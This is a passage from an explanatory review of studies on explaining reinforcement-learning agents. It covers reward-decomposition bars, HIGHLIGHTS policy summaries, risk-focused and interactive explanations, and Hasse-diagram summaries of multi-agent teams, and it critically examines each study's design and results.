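The maps themselves also depended too little on the network's final layers, which the researchers found by replacing its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. As a result, the maps distinguished poorly between actions and could not clearly show why an agent went left rather than right. The study is therefore evidence against using these maps in videos, but not against adding explanations to summaries in general.

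### Adding reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the saliency maps with bars showing the component Q-values because they expected bars to be easier to interpret.

The first of their two studies used four simulated cars on a highway, each with different rewards:

| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
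|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every car also lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the episode.

The second study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The basic rewards were 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for a blue ghost and −10 for dying. The researchers weighted these differently for each agent, so that one preferred normal pills, one power pills and one blue ghosts. For example, they multiplied all rewards except the one for power pills by 0.01 to produce the power-pill agent.

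Participants were again split into four groups. One saw clips chosen at random, which the researchers call frequency sampling because common states are more likely to appear. Another saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The other two groups saw the same two selections of states with reward bars added. Each summary covered eight states for a car agent and five for a Ms. Pac-Man agent.

For each pair of reward types, participants decided which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. The researchers recruited 164 crowd workers for each study. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants in the highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

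Reward bars improved people's answers in both the highway environment and Ms. Pac-Man. Each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them, with p between .014 and .018 for the four comparisons on the highway and p < .001 for all four in Ms. Pac-Man.

Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002), but the two did not differ significantly on the highway. Septon and colleagues suggest that the cars' behaviour was too limited for the selection to matter much. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts turn blue only for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pill, so random clips can easily miss a chase.

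Adding HIGHLIGHTS states to the reward bars from reward decomposition did not significantly improve people's answers in either study, although a modest benefit could go undetected in groups of 30 to 40 people.

### Closely matched priorities

Septon and colleagues report that the combination did help when an agent's priorities were close. They give two examples, the Fast and Furious car, which earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the blue-ghost agent, whose Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills were similar. The table shows the share of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

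| Group | Fast and Furious car | Blue-ghost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% (3–33) | 12% (0–23) |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% (10–42) | 30% (20–50) |
| Random states with bars | 44% (34–54) | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% (41–69) | 31% (17–46) |

(The paper gives both groups with bars the same interval for the blue-ghost agent, probably by mistake, so the table omits one.)

These results are only suggestive. For the car, the intervals of the two groups with bars overlap considerably, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. They give no separate figures for the Dazed and Confused car, whose two largest rewards were also 8 and 5.

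For the blue-ghost agent, people did about as well with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone as with clips and bars together, so the bars seem to have added nothing. Even the best group did no better than guessing among the three possible answers to each question.

### Videos and still images

The groups without reward bars watched videos, while the groups with bars saw one still image for each selected state. Septon and colleagues chose still images because the bars change from state to state and take time to read. Any difference between the groups with and without bars could therefore come from the bars, the lack of movement, or both.

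This could have biased the result in either direction. People can study a still image at their own pace, which may have made the bars look more helpful than they were. But movement can reveal an agent's goal. One participant noticed that the power-pill agent ate a power pill and then turned around, which a still image can't show. Towers and colleagues found that people identified an agent's goal best from a video.

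The use of still images may explain why it stopped mattering how states were selected once people had bars. A still image from a ghost chase shows only Pac-Man near a ghost, while a HIGHLIGHTS clip shows the chase itself. When Amitai and colleagues later showed bars together with videos of two possible actions, people did better than with either alone. However, they could not select states by the gap in Q-values, because the cars in those states had a strong incentive to return to their original path, so the two videos looked almost identical.

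Two more groups would have separated the effects, one with still images and no bars and one with videos and bars.

### Ranking priorities and predicting behaviour

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favored reward decomposition. They asked which type of reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars in reward decomposition show a value for each type.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the bars matched the correct answers even more closely. The researchers could not take the correct answers from the reward sizes, because the maze contains so many normal pills that an agent may focus on them even though each is worth little. They instead watched several full games and based the answers on the agents' actions and Q-values. The bars show those same Q-values, split by reward type, so participants could answer correctly by finding the tallest bar, without understanding how the agent played.

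The Ms. Pac-Man bars also covered only the action the agent chose, because many of the alternatives were redundant. The study therefore did not test contrastive explanations.

The researchers write that the learned values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy, and the agent does choose actions by summing these values. But the researchers trained the components with the hybrid reward architecture's update rule, so the bars may not accurately show the rewards the agent will collect.

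Even a correct ranking of priorities may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. Suppose two robots each earn 20 points for a delivery, but one loses 5 for a collision and the other loses 15. Both have the same ranking, with a delivery mattering more than a collision. At a new fork, turning left gives a 60% chance of a delivery and a 20% chance of a collision, while turning right gives a 50% chance of a delivery and no risk of a collision. The first robot's expected reward is 12 − 1 = 11 for left and 10 for right, so it turns left. The second robot's expected reward for left is only 12 − 3 = 9, so it turns right.

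Some agents don't have a single ranking at all, like the robot that slows down in crowded corridors and hurries through empty ones.

Huber and colleagues describe two 2019 studies by other researchers, in which programs chose the states that would best help a viewer reconstruct the agent's policy. Such a program has to make an assumption about how people generalise, such as that they expect the robot to act the same way in similar corridors. People predicted actions better when the assumption matched how they reasoned, but they seemed to reason differently in different contexts. HIGHLIGHTS needs no such assumption, but its examples may not generalise. For instance, two near-collisions show how the robot avoids people, but not which way it will turn at a fork.

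People may also need to know when to intervene. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) studies a setting where a person can stop the agent if they expect it to do badly. The study explains the whole policy because there may be no time to read an explanation of each decision. To stop the agent in time, the person must already know where it tends to fail, and a ranking of the agent's priorities would not show this.

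*xSRL* (2024) also combines local and global explanations, but for questions about safety. It selects the states with the highest estimated risk, so dangers aren't hidden in the total Q-value, though the risk estimate still has to be right. The user studies had 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Global explanations alone led to more correct answers than local ones alone on both reported measures (60% against 48%, and 74% against 69%). In Septon and colleagues' studies, local explanations contributed more, so which kind is more useful probably depends on the question.

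A fixed summary can't answer questions that its designer didn't anticipate. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a system that lets people explore an agent's behaviour interactively through visual demonstrations.

### Summaries of a team

When several agents work together, a clip of one agent may not show the team's plan. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarise a team's behaviour as a graph of tasks, called a Hasse diagram. Each node shows a task and the agents that completed it, and each arrow means that one task came before another. Their method builds the graph from the order in which each agent completed its tasks, then removes arrows that other arrows already imply.

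Suppose robot 1 fetches clean linen, robot 2 clears a corridor, and then they move a bed together. Robot 3 delivers medicine on its own. The diagram has arrows from the linen and the corridor to the bed, because those tasks came before moving the bed. It has no arrow between the medicine and the bed, because no robot did both tasks and the records don't show which came first.

The program also answers questions about particular tasks. To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 move the bed?", it looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the points where they moved it from other points in the recorded runs. The answer might be that the linen and the corridor *must* be finished first, and that the medicine *may* need to be. It answers "Why not?" questions similarly, by finding which conditions were missing. "What?" questions are about which tasks come next.

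The word "must" is too strong, because the answer is based only on what the team did in the recorded runs. If robot 1 always fetched linen first in those runs, the answer will present the linen as a requirement, even if the robots could move the bed without it. Someone could check this by running the team with no linen to fetch.

The researchers tested the summaries and the answers in separate studies. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline that described each agent separately. In the summary study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness, but not for understanding, satisfaction or any of the other four qualities.

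In the explanation study, 21 people did significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated them higher on all seven qualities. But the baseline contained no "may" conditions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

The summaries may also be less useful for larger teams. Each diagram covers one run, and participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. In a computer test with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so each plan would represent only one run in a hundred. In a warehouse test with four agents and 19 tasks, the program's answers to "When?" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.
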